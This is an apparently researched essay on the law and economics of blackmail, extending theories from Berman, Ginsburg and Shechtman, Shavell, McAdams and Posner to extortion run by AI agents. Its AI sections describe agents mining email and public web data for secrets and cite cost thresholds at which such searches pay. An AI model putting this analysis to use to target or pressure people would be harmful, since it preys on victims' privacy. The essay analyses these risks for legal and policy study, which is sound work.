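# Automated extortion by AI agents and the law and economics of blackmail

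## What blackmail is and why its illegality is a puzzle

Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat to do something otherwise lawful, typically to reveal a true secret unless the person it concerns pays. Extortion, in the narrow sense, is a demand backed by a threat to do something unlawful, such as burning down a house. In the broader sense, it is any demand backed by a threat, including blackmail. English and American law punish both. Judges, philosophers and economists have asked for about a century why the law should punish blackmail when the threatened act is legal. The law professor James Lindgren, whose 1984 article shaped the modern debate, called this "one of the most elusive intellectual puzzles in all of law".

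AI agents have given this question a practical side. These are systems built on an AI model that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, code and payments. An agent can read a person's files, pick out what that person would pay to hide, and haggle over the price. A human blackmailer has to spend time on each of those tasks for every new victim. Automated extortion is extortion in which agents do most of the searching, threatening or bargaining. Scholars developed their explanations of blackmail with human blackmailers in mind, and some of those explanations depend heavily on how much effort the blackmailer puts in.

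### The mailbox case

An office administrator has permission to search a company's mailboxes. While looking for an invoice, the administrator finds messages showing that a married employee is having an affair, and writes to the employee asking for $10,000 to keep quiet. The administrator could legally have told the employee's spouse, and could legally have asked the employee for $10,000, but offering silence in return for the money is a crime.

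The example assumes that no contract or privacy statute forbids the administrator from telling the spouse, though many workplaces have such rules. If telling the spouse were itself unlawful, the case would be ordinary extortion, and its illegality would not be a puzzle.

The affair and the sum come from the legal philosopher Mitchell Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, who starts from what he calls the threat principle. Ordinarily, if a person may do a thing, that person may also threaten to do it, and if the act is forbidden, so is the threat. Crossing acts with threats gives four combinations:

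| | The threat is permissible | The threat is impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| **The act is permissible** | Bargaining: a key employee threatens to quit unless wages rise | Blackmail: the administrator threatens to tell the spouse |
| **The act is impermissible** | A rare exception: nuclear deterrence | Extortion: a gang threatens to burn down a shop |

The threat principle holds that threatening an act is wrong if and only if the act itself is wrong. Bargaining and extortion fit this principle. Blackmail is an exception, because demanding money to keep a secret is wrong even when revealing the secret would be permissible. Nuclear deterrence is perhaps another exception, because a government may be justified in threatening an attack that it would be wrong to carry out.

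English law did not always contain this anomaly. Ginsburg and Shechtman's *Blackmail*, a 1979 paper published in 1993, traces how it arose. Between 1757 and 1827, the statutes punished people who sought money by threatening death, arson or accusation of an infamous crime. Killing and arson were already crimes. Accusing someone without reasonable grounds was also unlawful, and hiding a felony that one believed had happened was itself an offence. Anyone who offered silence about a crime for money was therefore either threatening to make an unlawful accusation or offering to hide a felony unlawfully.

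In 1827 Parliament made it a crime to send a letter demanding money "with menaces, and without any reasonable or probable cause". Menaces is an old word for threats, and the new wording could cover a threat to do something legal. The first clear instance that Ginsburg and Shechtman cite dates from 1895. A man had threatened to tell another man's wife about her husband's alleged indecent behaviour, which is close to the mailbox case.

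Judges then had trouble separating the offence from ordinary business. The Motor Trade Association, which lawfully fixed car prices, kept a "stop list" of dealers who sold at other prices, and its members refused to supply anyone on it. In 1926 a jury convicted one of its officials, Percy Denyer, of blackmail for offering to keep a garage off the list if it paid £250. Two years later, in a related case, Lord Justice Scrutton wrote that he could not understand the reasoning behind that conviction. He argued that a landowner who may build a house that spoils a neighbour's view may surely accept £1,000 not to build it. The House of Lords took a middle position in 1937, holding that a person who demands money as the alternative to a lawful but harmful act must have some legitimate purpose beyond getting the money. The association met this test because it was enforcing its prices. The administrator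 has no such purpose, but explaining why that should matter requires a theory.

### Legal, moral and economic versions of the puzzle

Berman separates a legal puzzle about blackmail from a moral one, because an act can be lawful but morally wrong. He imagines a man who sees an acquaintance leaving a gay bar and threatens to out him to friends and coworkers. Outing him would be lawful, but most people would think it wrong. The threat is therefore blackmail legally, but morally it is extortion, a threat to do a wrong. Berman treats telling a deceived wife about her husband's affair as both lawful and morally permissible, so threatening to tell her raises both puzzles. The legal puzzle is why the law punishes the threat but not the disclosure, and the moral puzzle is how it becomes wrong to threaten something that is permissible to do. Readers who think the administrator should stay out of other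 people's marriages can substitute another secret without affecting the distinction.

In *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*, Levy (2007) addresses part of the legal puzzle by arguing that hurtful disclosures stay legal because society values freedom of speech above freedom from emotional injury, so the law can still punish emotional injury where speech is not at stake. This works well for the outing case but less well for the affair if Berman is right that telling the spouse isn't wrong and so doesn't need free speech to excuse it.

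Scholars disagree about whether any of this amounts to a paradox. *Truth and Consequences* (Gordon, 1993) argues that it does not. A contradiction arises only on the premise that people may always threaten, for money, to do what they may lawfully do, and that premise is false, since citizens may vote as they please but may not sell their votes. A threat also reaches a different person from a disclosure. The administrator would threaten the employee but tell the spouse, and the law can have separate reasons for regulating each. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (Westen, 2012), however, argues that some cases are real paradoxes. It traces their criminal status to an intuition that people who cause a justifiable harm are still culpable if causing it was their purpose. Gordon seems right about the logic, and Berman agrees with her that blackmail is no strict paradox. But showing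 that the law may treat threats differently from disclosures does not give a reason to do so.

Blackmail puzzles economists for a different reason. Once the administrator knows about the affair, the deal looks like an ordinary sale. The employee would rather lose $10,000 than have the spouse find out, and the administrator would rather have the money than tell. The threat resembles any seller's refusal to hand over goods until the buyer pays. The law generally favours voluntary exchanges, so it is unclear why it forbids this one. Most writers in law and economics accept that the exchange is voluntary and explain the ban by arguing that blackmail wastes resources. Berman denies that the exchange is voluntary in the relevant sense, because he regards blackmail as a form of coercion.

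### What the statutes cover

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) is a template that legislatures can adopt or adapt. By the institute's count, it influenced 34 new American criminal codes between 1962 and 1983. Section 223.4 treats extortion as a kind of theft, committed by purposely obtaining someone's property through any of seven kinds of threat. One is a threat to "expose any secret tending to subject any person to hatred, contempt or ridicule", which covers a threat to reveal the affair. Because the crime requires obtaining property, an administrator whose demand fails has at most attempted it.

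A person who honestly claims the money as restitution for the harm that the threat concerns has a defence. A shopkeeper who threatens to report a thief unless the thief pays for the goods could use it, but it would not cover the administrator, because the affair has not harmed them.

The section's last item is a catch-all that covers threats to "inflict any other harm which would not benefit the actor". *Intentionally Harming Others Without Benefit to Oneself* (2023) disputes the principle behind this apparent general test for blackmail, arguing that a harm which brings the actor nothing may still do justified good to a third party. A deceived spouse who learns the truth might be one such third party. In a survey experiment that compared theories and statutes, *Testing Competing Theories* (2013) found that the wording of the section as a whole and Berman's account matched people's intuitions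 about blackmail better than the alternatives did.

In England and Wales, by contrast, section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968* defines blackmail as an "unwarranted demand with menaces" made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper means of reinforcing it. An administrator who knows that the employee owes nothing lacks the first belief, so the demand is unwarranted. The demand completes the offence whether or not the employee pays, and a threat that somebody else will tell the spouse also counts. The maximum sentence is fourteen years.

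Federal law in the United States is narrower and milder. Section 873 of Title 18 of the United States Code, headed "Blackmail", applies to anyone who demands or receives something of value "under a threat of informing, or as a consideration for not informing", about a violation of federal law. An affair does not ordinarily violate federal law, so section 873 does not cover the mailbox case. Section 875(d) covers it if the message crosses a state or national border. That section applies to communications sent with intent to extort that contain "any threat to injure the property or reputation of the addressee" or of someone else. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, compared with one year under section 873.

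In 1942 an American appeals court applied the forerunner of section 875(d) to a man who had told the Aluminum Association that he might distribute a pamphlet blaming aluminium pans for diabetes. Ginsburg and Shechtman report that the court treated the truth of his claims, and his right to publish them, as irrelevant. It was illegal for him to charge for withholding a pamphlet that he was free to distribute.

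### Chance finds and deliberate searches

The administrator discovered the affair while looking for an invoice. This is opportunistic blackmail, in which the blackmailer learns the secret by chance, without spending anything on a search. It would be entrepreneurial blackmail if the administrator had spent a week searching mailboxes for a secret in order to sell silence about it. Gordon builds her "central case" on a pure form of entrepreneurial blackmail, in which the blackmailer acquires the information only to get money or some other advantage from the victim and has no wish to publish it except as leverage.

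This difference doesn't matter under any of the statutes above. It matters in the economic theories, because the objection that blackmail wastes effort is hard to apply to a blackmailer who made no effort.

AI agents blur the line between searching for secrets and finding them by chance. Suppose that a company runs an agent over its mail to sort invoices, and some of the messages are about an affair. The agent already processes those messages, so an instruction to flag anything embarrassing adds very little to the cost. The operator, meaning the person or group who sets the agent its goal and runs it, can then search on purpose for little more than the cost of a chance find. The search cost is the cost of examining one target's information for something worth hiding, where the target is the person or organisation that is to pay.

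### Three stages of extortion

Blackmail over a secret runs through three stages, and an agent could take over work in each of them:

1. **Finding the secret.** An agent could read a mailbox, or gather scattered public traces of a person, and pick out what that person would most want to hide.
2. **Threatening and bargaining.** An agent could write the demand, set the sum by what it has learned of the target's means (a tailored demand), and answer the target's replies.
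3. **Revealing or keeping silent.** An agent could send the secret to its recipient, such as a spouse, an employer or the public, or withhold it after payment.

In the mailbox case, only the middle stage is a crime. Reading the messages was within the administrator's job, and telling the spouse would have been legal.

### Stolen secrets and lawfully obtained ones

Most known AI-assisted extortion is different because it relies on stolen data or encrypted files. In ransomware, the standard form, criminals break into a computer, encrypt its files and charge for restoring them. Newer versions add a threat to leak the files, a practice called double extortion. Breaking into the computer is already a crime, so these cases are unlawful under any theory of blackmail.

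In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) ran a language model over half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Without human help, the model found an executive who was having an affair with another employee. In the test's scenario, an attacker has already taken control of the victim's machine. The secret is the same kind that the administrator found in the mailbox case, but the attacker gets it by breaking in rather than with permission, so the puzzle no longer arises.

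The puzzle returns wherever the information was lawfully obtained. The blackmailer may have had permission to see it, as with the administrator or an agent that an employer has assigned to sort mail. The information may also come from public posts or, where privacy law allows the purchase, from data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal records. Gathering public information has become cheap. The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from little more than a name and an affiliation and assembles a profile from public web pages within 10 minutes, for under $3, with over 90% of its facts correct.

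Such an agent can infer facts that appear on no single page by combining details from several. In one illustration, a researcher posts an acceptance email for a first paper with the name blacked out, and elsewhere praises the food near campus. The agent can use the region displayed on the post to narrow the campus to one university, then find the researcher's name in the conference's public list of accepted papers.

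Chen and colleagues measured profiling in general, though, and a profile that lists employers and home towns may contain nothing anyone would pay to hide. The error rate also matters, because if an agent wrongly concludes that someone is having an affair, telling the spouse may be defamation, which would make the demand extortion in the narrow sense rather than blackmail.

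## The view that blackmail wastes resources

### Digging up secrets and burying them again

The main economic argument against blackmail is that it encourages people to spend resources uncovering secrets that they are then paid to keep hidden. In 1979 Douglas Ginsburg, then a professor at Harvard Law School, and his student Paul Shechtman imagined a potential blackmailer, B, who expects $200 of research to turn up something that another person, A, would pay $300 to keep quiet. If blackmail is legal, B does the research and collects the money, ending up $100 better off while A is $300 worse off. Together they have lost the $200 spent on research, since the $300 only moved from A to B, and the secret is as well hidden as it was at the start. Ginsburg and Shechtman argued that a sensible lawmaker would not tolerate people "digging up dirt, at real resource cost, and then reburying it".

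This argument is meant to explain how blackmail differs from the ordinary sale it resembles. Before B went looking for damaging information, A had B's silence for nothing, so buying it makes A better off only compared with A's position after the search. A law that allowed such sales would give B a reason to search. The economist Ronald Coase endorsed the argument in *Blackmail* (1988), and most later work in law and economics builds on it or disputes it.

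Newspapers also pay reporters to find embarrassing information, so Ginsburg and Shechtman needed a rule for secrets that have a legitimate buyer. Suppose a newspaper offers B $200 for embarrassing information about A, and the research costs B $180. B does the research, decides that publishing would be wrong, and offers to keep quiet if A pays. Under their rule, B may ask A for up to $200 but not for $300. At $200, A only matches the newspaper's offer, and B would have done the same research anyway. At $300, research that costs $250 becomes profitable, although no newspaper would have paid enough to cover it. The higher price therefore encourages people to do extra research to find secrets that nobody will publish.

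Their general test is whether carrying out the threat would materially benefit the threatener. In their example, B wants a fence for privacy, and it will block A's view of a mountain. B gains privacy from the first six feet and nothing from any height beyond that. B may charge A to keep the fence lower than six feet, because B would give up some privacy. But B's only reason to threaten to build to ten feet is that A might pay. B might even have to put up the useless four feet to show that the threat is serious, and then take them down again.

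Under this test, Lord Justice Scrutton's landowner does not commit blackmail, provided that the house would have been worth something to him. The office administrator does, because telling the spouse would bring no material gain. The test is close to the Model Penal Code's catch-all provision on harms that "would not benefit the actor", though Ginsburg and Shechtman think that wording may be too lenient with the reporter who demands $300, since the demand is wasteful even though the reporter would gain $200 by publishing.

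The test awkwardly excludes any enjoyment B might get from hurting A. Ginsburg and Shechtman concede that economic theory gives no reason to count that enjoyment less than B's enjoyment of privacy. They leave it out because courts cannot easily find out what B feels, and because someone who really wanted a spite fence would usually just build it.

### The secret found by accident

James Lindgren objected that opportunistic blackmail wastes no resources on searching for information, so the theory cannot explain why the administrator's demand is a crime. This objection has remained a problem for the theory.

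A defender could accept this and say that opportunistic blackmail ought to be legal. Berman, who considers the gap a weakness in the theory but not a fatal one, finds it telling that its defenders won't say so. They could also argue that courts can't easily tell a chance find from a search. Richard McAdams rejects that excuse in *Group Norms, Gossip, and Blackmail* (1996). He notes that, on one influential reading, contract law already treats information that people worked for differently from information they stumbled on, and that criminal courts usually examine individual cases more carefully than civil courts do. His answer is weaker for an agent that sorts invoices and flags secrets in the same pass, although the operator's written instructions might show what the agent was looking for.

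Coase also replied that even when the blackmailer finds the secret by accident, "resources would certainly be employed in the blackmailing transaction". Lindgren answered that every bargain uses resources. People haggle anyway because each side expects its gain to outweigh the trouble.

In a 1993 postscript, Ginsburg and Shechtman reply by considering what happens if the employee refuses to pay. Telling the spouse would then take the administrator some effort and earn nothing except a reputation for carrying out threats. They argue that this reputation is valuable only to someone who expects to blackmail again. So even if the administrator found the secret by accident, demanding payment is already a business decision. They add that a finder who approaches the target learns that damaging information pays, and so has a reason to look for more.

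Berman rebuts this argument. Telling the spouse takes almost no effort, and he quotes the economist Steven Shavell's remark about how little it takes to mail a photograph. A blackmailer whose target refuses may also tell out of spite, and Ginsburg and Shechtman had already admitted that spite is a preference like any other. A reputation for carrying out threats is also useful in wage talks and property deals, so building one need not be an investment in blackmail. A later model in Shavell and Spier's *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002) further weakens the argument. In that model, a threat extracts no money if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off and the threatener cannot commit to it. If telling the spouse were as burdensome and pointless as the postscript's argument requires, an employee facing a one-off demand could safely refuse.

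The argument still holds where someone learns from a lucky find that secrets pay. An administrator who has made $10,000 from one affair has a reason to look for another. None of these writers discussed AI agents, but the temptation should be stronger for someone who already runs one over the company's mail, and a law that let people profit from secrets they find by chance would increase that temptation.

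### Precautions and harmless pleasures

Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, argued that blackmail can waste resources even when the blackmailer spends nothing, because it changes how potential targets behave. If anyone who happened on a secret could charge for keeping it, people would take too many precautions against chance discovery and give up innocent but embarrassing activities.

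Ginsburg and Shechtman had described a similar loss. A likes to chew tobacco in public, and C, who is fond of A, would think less of A for it. A stranger who sees A chewing has no reason to find C and report it. If the stranger could charge A for silence, A might give up tobacco. A would lose a pleasure, and C, who never knew about the tobacco, would gain nothing. The example works only if C is concerned for A's sake. It does not fully apply to the mailbox case, because a deceived spouse has their own interests at stake.

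Berman doubts that the risk of blackmail over innocent conduct would be large enough to change how people behave, as Shavell's argument requires. Even if it were, he says, the argument covers only conduct that society has no interest in reducing, which leaves out chance discoveries of fraud or cruelty. Lindgren adds, and McAdams agrees, that people who fear gossip already hide things whether or not blackmail is legal, so only the extra hiding that legal blackmail would cause counts against it.

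Berman's first doubt is about how likely a person is to meet a blackmailer. Shavell's argument is weak if that chance is tiny, and it gets stronger as the chance rises.

### Gossip

McAdams uses the fact that people enjoy gossip to defend the ban. He argues that too much comes out if blackmail is illegal, because targets cannot pay finders to keep quiet, and too little comes out if it is legal, because silence is easier to sell than the secret. The finder usually has one target, who already knows the facts, but may have many possible recipients, who don't know that there is anything to buy. It is also hard to offer a secret for sale without giving it away. If the administrator offers the spouse "information about your marriage" for a fee, the spouse can probably guess the rest, and a vaguer offer won't persuade anyone to pay.

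Invented figures illustrate how this distorts the outcome. Suppose the employee would pay $10,000 for silence and the spouse would pay $12,000 for the truth. Reaching a deal costs the administrator $100 with the employee and $3,000 with the spouse. The administrator nets $9,900 from silence and $9,000 from disclosure, and so keeps quiet even though the spouse values the truth more than the employee values silence.

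McAdams thinks that informal social rules correct excessive disclosure better than excessive secrecy. Someone who spreads a friend's medical history risks general disapproval among people who know one another, because they can all see that the story got out. They see no such sign when someone takes money to hide what the group ought to know. A ban on blackmail combined with ordinary privacy norms should therefore come closer to the right amount of disclosure than a legal market in blackmail would.

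Berman objects that McAdams overlooks the norms against blackmailing that would survive legalisation. McAdams had considered these norms in a footnote and thought them weak, because usually only the two people involved know that one paid for the other's silence. Berman's other objection is harder to answer. If a better distribution of information is enough to justify making something a crime, the same reasoning would support criminal laws that force people to disclose some things and forbid them to hide others. McAdams presents his argument as a supplement to the waste theory, but it needs a different premise from that theory's claim that blackmailers waste effort digging up information only to rebury it.

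The most useful part of his article for automated extortion is a short passage on strangers. Privacy norms may not bind people with no social connection, but such people rarely gossip about one another, because people like to talk to acquaintances about other acquaintances. Someone who finds a stranger's secret and cannot charge for silence will probably stay silent anyway.

An operator who uses an agent to search thousands of strangers' records fits that description closely. The operator has never met the employee or the spouse and has no one to entertain with the story. Lindgren's objection was strongest where the finder would otherwise gossip, because the target would then welcome the chance to buy silence. This operator would not otherwise gossip, so if the inference holds, the hardest case for the waste theory is less of a problem here.

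### Whether waste justifies a crime

Berman asks the economists why blackmail should be a crime when many other wasteful activities are legal. On their own assumptions, criminal punishment makes sense only if it reduces blackmail using fewer resources than the alternatives. Courts already refuse to enforce blackmail contracts, and legislatures could also let targets sue. The law professor Joseph Isenbergh thought that refusing enforcement might be enough, because a target won't pay much for a promise that the blackmailer can break freely.

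A formal model by Fernando Gómez and Juan-José Ganuza leads to the opposite conclusion, that blackmail would be about as common if courts refused to enforce the contracts and ordered refunds as if the contracts were fully binding. The criminal law would then have to do more to deter blackmail. Berman replies that the model assumes a target can sue at no cost and without spreading the secret further. A husband who sues for a refund after his wife has learned of his affair may reveal it to the whole town.

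The writers also disagree about how well the existing ban works. McAdams notes that Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, found 124 reported cases of blackmail prosecutions. Posner suggested that cases are rare because blackmail is rare. Berman thinks it more likely that many targets pay quietly. He points out that a rational blackmailer can set the price low enough that the target would rather pay than go to the police. If he is right, the criminal law is least likely to reach small demands.

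### When a search costs $2

The figures from here on are this report's own and extend Ginsburg and Shechtman's example to AI agents. Suppose an agent can do B's $200 of research for $2. The $2 is an assumed round number, but it is close to what Chen and colleagues' agent spent on a profile.

The waste in each case falls by 99 per cent. If nothing else changed, the objection based on waste would be much weaker. But a target who would pay only $10 or $50 was not worth a $200 search and may be worth a $2 one. If B's agent searches a hundred people at $2 each, it wastes $200, as B did in the original example, but a hundred people now face a demand instead of one.

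Real searches often find nothing, and some targets refuse to pay. A search is worth making when

**q × r × P > s + F**

where *q* is the chance that the search finds a usable secret, *r* is the chance that the target then pays, *P* is the payment, *s* is the search cost and *F* is the punishment that the operator expects, averaged over all searches and put in money. The condition leaves out the cost of bargaining, which an agent would also reduce. Dividing the right-hand side by *q × r* gives the smallest payment that makes a search worthwhile:

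| Assumptions | Search costs $200 | Search costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every search finds a secret and every target pays | $200 | $2 |
| One search in ten finds a secret, and half the targets pay | $4,000 | $40 |
| The same odds, with $1 of expected punishment per search | $4,020 | $60 |

With the odds in the second row, only one search in twenty brings in any money. Searching someone who would pay $50 then earns $2.50 on average and costs $2, so it is barely profitable. Searching someone who would pay $10 earns only 50 cents on average, so that person is still safe. The operator would need a better than one in five chance of being paid for a $10 target to be profitable.

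Expected punishment matters more when searching is cheap. Each dollar of expected punishment per search adds $20 to the threshold in both columns. That is trivial for B in the original example, but it raises the threshold by half for the operator with the $2 agent, enough to rule out the $50 target. This could make criminal law a better deterrent, but Berman's point about low prices suggests a limit. If most people who receive a $50 demand pay and forget about it, the expected punishment may shrink along with the search cost.

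Total waste on searching is the number of searches times the cost of each. Say that operators used to make 1,000 searches a year at $200, for a total of $200,000. At $2 a search:

- 50,000 searches cost $100,000, so total waste has halved.
- 100,000 searches cost $200,000, the same as before.
- 500,000 searches cost $1 million, five times as much.

More generally, if the price of a search falls to a hundredth of its former level, total waste rises only if the number of searches grows more than a hundredfold. That could well happen at first, since far more people could pay $50 to keep a secret than could pay $4,000. But if more than one person in a hundred was already worth a $200 search, there aren't enough people for a hundredfold increase, unless rival operators search the same people or come back each year for new material. Once agents are searching everyone who has anything to hide, any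 further fall in price only reduces the waste, and if the price falls far enough, the search waste almost disappears even though the number of targets is at its highest.

Suppose that each of the hundred people in the earlier comparison has a secret and pays $50, for a total of $5,000, compared with the $300 that A paid. The theory treats these payments as transfers, so it counts $200 of waste in both situations. But most people would think it worse for a hundred people to be blackmailed than for one. An economist who wants to agree with them has to find a loss other than the search, and Shavell's argument about precautions is the obvious place to look.

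### What people would do to avoid a search

People usually know whether they have something to hide. Suppose a search would certainly find a person's secret, the demand would be $4,000, and the person has an even chance of paying it. If operators search one person in 10,000 each year, the expected payment is 20 cents a year, and Berman is right to doubt that anyone would change their behaviour over that. If agents search everybody once a year, the expected payment is $2,000, and it would be sensible for that person to spend a good deal to avoid being found out. They might spend even more because the calculation ignores the harm of exposure if they refuse to pay.

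Shavell described a world where blackmail is legal. Automated extortion would create the same incentives even if illegal, to the extent that operators expected to get away with it. The theory then predicts that the loss shifts from searching to avoidance. If a million people each spent $20 a year protecting themselves, the total would be $20 million, ten times the cost of searching them all at $2 each.

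Potential victims would spend some of the money on ordinary precautions, such as keeping private matters off a work account, and some on services that remove personal details from data brokers' lists. These measures can work. If they cut the chance of finding a usable secret from one in ten to one in fifty, the smallest payment worth pursuing rises from $40 to $200, ignoring expected punishment. But they may also just send the operator to somebody less careful, in which case part of the spending protects one person by exposing another.

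Self-censorship would be harder to see. Someone might decide not to write an email about a failing marriage, or not to ask a chatbot a question about an illness. Like the tobacco, the email and the question are things that the person valued and that harmed nobody else.

All of this is a prediction from the theory, not a measurement. Evidence that people write less down would not be enough to confirm it, because they also worry about hackers, employers and gossip. A fair test would have to isolate the restraint that comes from fear of a demand for money, for example by comparing people before and after they learn how little it costs to have an agent search their mail.

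Under this prediction, avoidance is also a loss only where the conduct was harmless. If an embezzler stops embezzling for fear of an agent's search, the employer benefits. Posner considered the kinds of secret that a blackmailer might threaten to reveal and found none where he could be confident that blackmail benefited society on balance, but he admitted that the arguments were inconclusive for undetected crimes.

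## The view that blackmail can enforce law and morals

### Fear of having to pay

Defenders of blackmail have people like that embezzler in mind. They argue that the fear of having to pay for silence makes people behave better, and that a ban removes this benefit.

The economist Robin Hanson argues on the blog Overcoming Bias that legal blackmail would discourage embarrassing conduct more than gossip alone does. He observes that the people who most dislike having their embarrassing activities discouraged seem to prefer that blackmail stay illegal. Critics say blackmail would act as a private law outside anyone's control and would punish people too much. Hanson replies that gossip has the same fault and is legal. For people who object to the blackmailer's greed, he suggests legalising only "charity blackmail", in which the payment goes to charity. He expects few would support even that, and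 concludes that greed isn't their main objection.

Hanson also quotes Richard Posner's suggestion that the ban reflects the interests of an elite, because legislators and judges can easily imagine themselves as targets. That explanation fits when only wealthy people are worth investigating. If a $2 search makes a $50 demand profitable, ordinary employees have reason to want the ban too.

Block and McGee (1998), in *Blackmail and "Economic" Analysis*, treat the payment as a sign of misconduct. They suggest that even legal behaviour "cannot have been too good" if people will pay to conceal it. But people will also pay to conceal an illness, so the case for blackmail as a deterrent depends on which secrets blackmailers threaten to reveal. A contributor to the economics website Econlib would be inclined to support legal blackmail as private law enforcement if most demands concerned bank robberies,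 but suspects that most involve sex, gender and drugs.

*Blackmail, Extortion, and Exchange* (Block and Anderson 2000) lists the law professor Jennifer Gerarda Brown among the defenders of the ban on blackmail, although the title of her 1993 article, *Blackmail as Private Justice*, sounds like support for the view that blackmail can enforce law and morals. Walter Block later turned her title into an assertion in a paper he co-wrote, *Blackmail Is Private Justice*.

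### Whether two lawful acts can make a crime

Block, a libertarian economist, would legalise blackmail even if it deterred nobody. *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1999) argues that combining two legal acts, such as asking for money and revealing an affair, cannot make an illegal one. Block's premise is that the law should forbid only violations of people's bodies and property, including by threat or fraud. In the mailbox case, the employee owns the $10,000 but does not own the spouse's ignorance. Block also thinks both sides gain. In his example, a husband pays $1,000 for silence worth $5,000 to him, so he gains $4,000.

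Block was replying to Russell Hardin's *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1993), an article with the same title. Hardin, a political theorist, points out that a person may legally own a gun and fire it, but may not kill somebody with it. Block answers that Hardin has misdescribed the act, because firing at an innocent person violates that person's rights even if the bullet misses.

That answer is fair, but if Block gives it, he can no longer rely on his slogan. If firing a gun can be lawful or unlawful depending on where it points, a request for money might be lawful or unlawful depending on what comes with it. Gordon's example of selling a vote works the same way. Block can still say that a shot invades someone's body and a demand for money doesn't, but his argument then depends entirely on his premise about property. That premise also has consequences that many defenders of blackmail would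 not want. Block argues that nobody can own a reputation, because it consists of other people's thoughts, so he would also legalise libel. An operator whose agent wrongly accused people of affairs and charged them for silence would then be acting legally.

Hardin thinks lawmakers can't decide whether blackmail should be legal by inspecting a single deal. They have to compare whole systems of rules and ask which one people could expect to be better off under. His example is plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor offers a lighter charge for a guilty plea and threatens a trial otherwise. Block considers this indistinguishable from blackmail and would allow both. Hardin thinks whether to allow plea bargains depends on whether courts work better with them than without them.

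His most favourable case for blackmail involves a secret that a newspaper would buy, where the target would pay slightly more than the newspaper. The table ranks each side's outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with the blackmailer's ranking first:

| | Target refuses | Target pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Blackmailer tells the newspaper** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Blackmailer keeps quiet** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

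Without an enforceable contract, the blackmailer does better by telling whether or not the target pays, because the newspaper pays for the story. The target also does better by refusing to pay, whatever the blackmailer does. Both end up with their third-best outcome, although both would prefer the deal in which the target pays and the blackmailer keeps quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which an enforceable contract would solve.

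The administrator has no newspaper to sell the secret to, and in Hardin's version of the game without a press buyer, a blackmailer gains nothing by telling if the target refuses. An operator whose agent reads thousands of strangers' messages would nearly always be in that position, because newspapers don't want most people's secrets. Hardin's argument from mutual advantage therefore doesn't apply to blackmail on a mass scale, though it may apply to blackmail over a film star's affair.

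Block thinks both sides gain from a payment for silence with or without another buyer, so he asks why another buyer should matter. Whether the target gains depends on what would happen if nobody could sell silence. Block compares the target with someone whose secret a compulsive gossip knows, and the target is better off paying than having the secret told. But McAdams suggested that a stranger who cannot charge for silence will probably say nothing. Compared with that outcome, a target who pays only loses money.

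Hardin also worries that one blackmailer may follow another, each with a legal right to charge. Block considers this no worse than paying a butcher and then a baker. He adds that rival blackmailers would ruin one another's business, because a secret that dozens of people know is hardly a secret. AI agents weaken this reply, because dozens of operators could use them to search the same mailbox and find the same affair, and each could still charge for silence as long as the spouse didn't know.

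Hardin leaves open whether the ban on blackmail should stay. He treats it as an empirical question, and wrote in 1993 that little effort had gone into answering it.

### Why private enforcers overdo it

In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (working paper 1974, journal article 1975) analysed blackmail as a form of law enforcement. They were responding to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who had proposed letting private firms catch offenders and keep the fines. England had once relied on a similar system, in which Parliament and local authorities paid bounties for convictions and there were no public prosecutors.

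A blackmailer seems to fit this scheme well. An offender will pay up to the cost of the punishment to avoid being turned in. The offender is then about as badly off as after a conviction, but the money goes to the blackmailer instead of the state.

Landes and Posner object that private enforcers would catch too many people. Suppose that a wrong does $1,000 of harm and that the police catch one wrongdoer in ten. A $10,000 fine then produces an expected penalty of $1,000, which equals the harm. A $2,000 fine would produce the same expected penalty if the police caught half of all wrongdoers, but that would take more police, so the state sets the fine high to spend less on catching people.

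A private enforcer sees the $10,000 as a prize and spends more on catching people. The table shows what happens if the fine stays at $10,000:

| Enforcer | Chance of catching a wrongdoer | Expected penalty | Fine that would match the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Private enforcer | 1 in 2 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| AI agent | 9 in 10 | $9,000 | $1,111 |

The private enforcer imposes an expected penalty of five times the harm, and the agent imposes one of nine times the harm. In economic terms, penalties this high cause a loss because they deter some forbidden acts that do more good than harm. For example, a builder might save $3,000 by starting work a week before a permit arrives, while costing the neighbours $1,000. The builder would go ahead if the expected penalty were $1,000, leaving everyone together $2,000 better off, but would wait if it were $5,000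 or $9,000.

This result holds generally in their model. When the fine goes up, a well-run public force can spend less and catch a smaller share of offenders, but competing private firms always catch a larger share. Firms keep entering until the fines they collect only just cover their costs. At a one-in-two chance of capture, they would therefore spend $5,000 for every $1,000 wrong, which adds to the search waste.

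Block and Anderson reject this whole approach as central planning, and take a private enforcer's willingness to invest as evidence that the spending is worthwhile. They also object that a formula which only minimises costs could justify executing someone for stealing bubble gum. That is a serious criticism of the formula, but it does little to support the case for blackmail, because a blackmailer's price need not be proportionate to the wrong either.

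A better reply is that cheap agents could let the state lower the fine, which it set high because catching people was expensive. If an agent can catch nine wrongdoers in ten for very little, the legislature could cut the fine to about $1,111 and remove the excess. Posner conceded, in a passage that Block and Anderson quote, that private enforcers' costs might be low enough to make private enforcement more efficient overall.

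This reply has two problems. First, the police can buy agents too, so their low price isn't by itself a reason to leave enforcement to blackmailers. Second, the blackmailer's price in the mailbox case is set by what an employee would lose if a spouse learned of an affair, and a legislature cannot lower that loss as it can lower a fine.

Landes and Posner think that when a society chooses not to regulate some embarrassing activity, it has judged that policing it would waste resources, but blackmailers would police it anyway. Block and Anderson think Landes and Posner trust politics too much, and add that allowing something is not the same as encouraging it.

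### Posner's seven kinds of secret

*Blackmail, Privacy, and Freedom of Contract* (Posner, 1993) divides secrets into seven kinds. Berman reports that Posner found the case against blackmail inconclusive for both undetected crimes and disreputable acts that break no enforced law. The table draws on Berman's list and the passages that Block and Anderson quote, and adds what each category implies for an agent that searches everyone's files.

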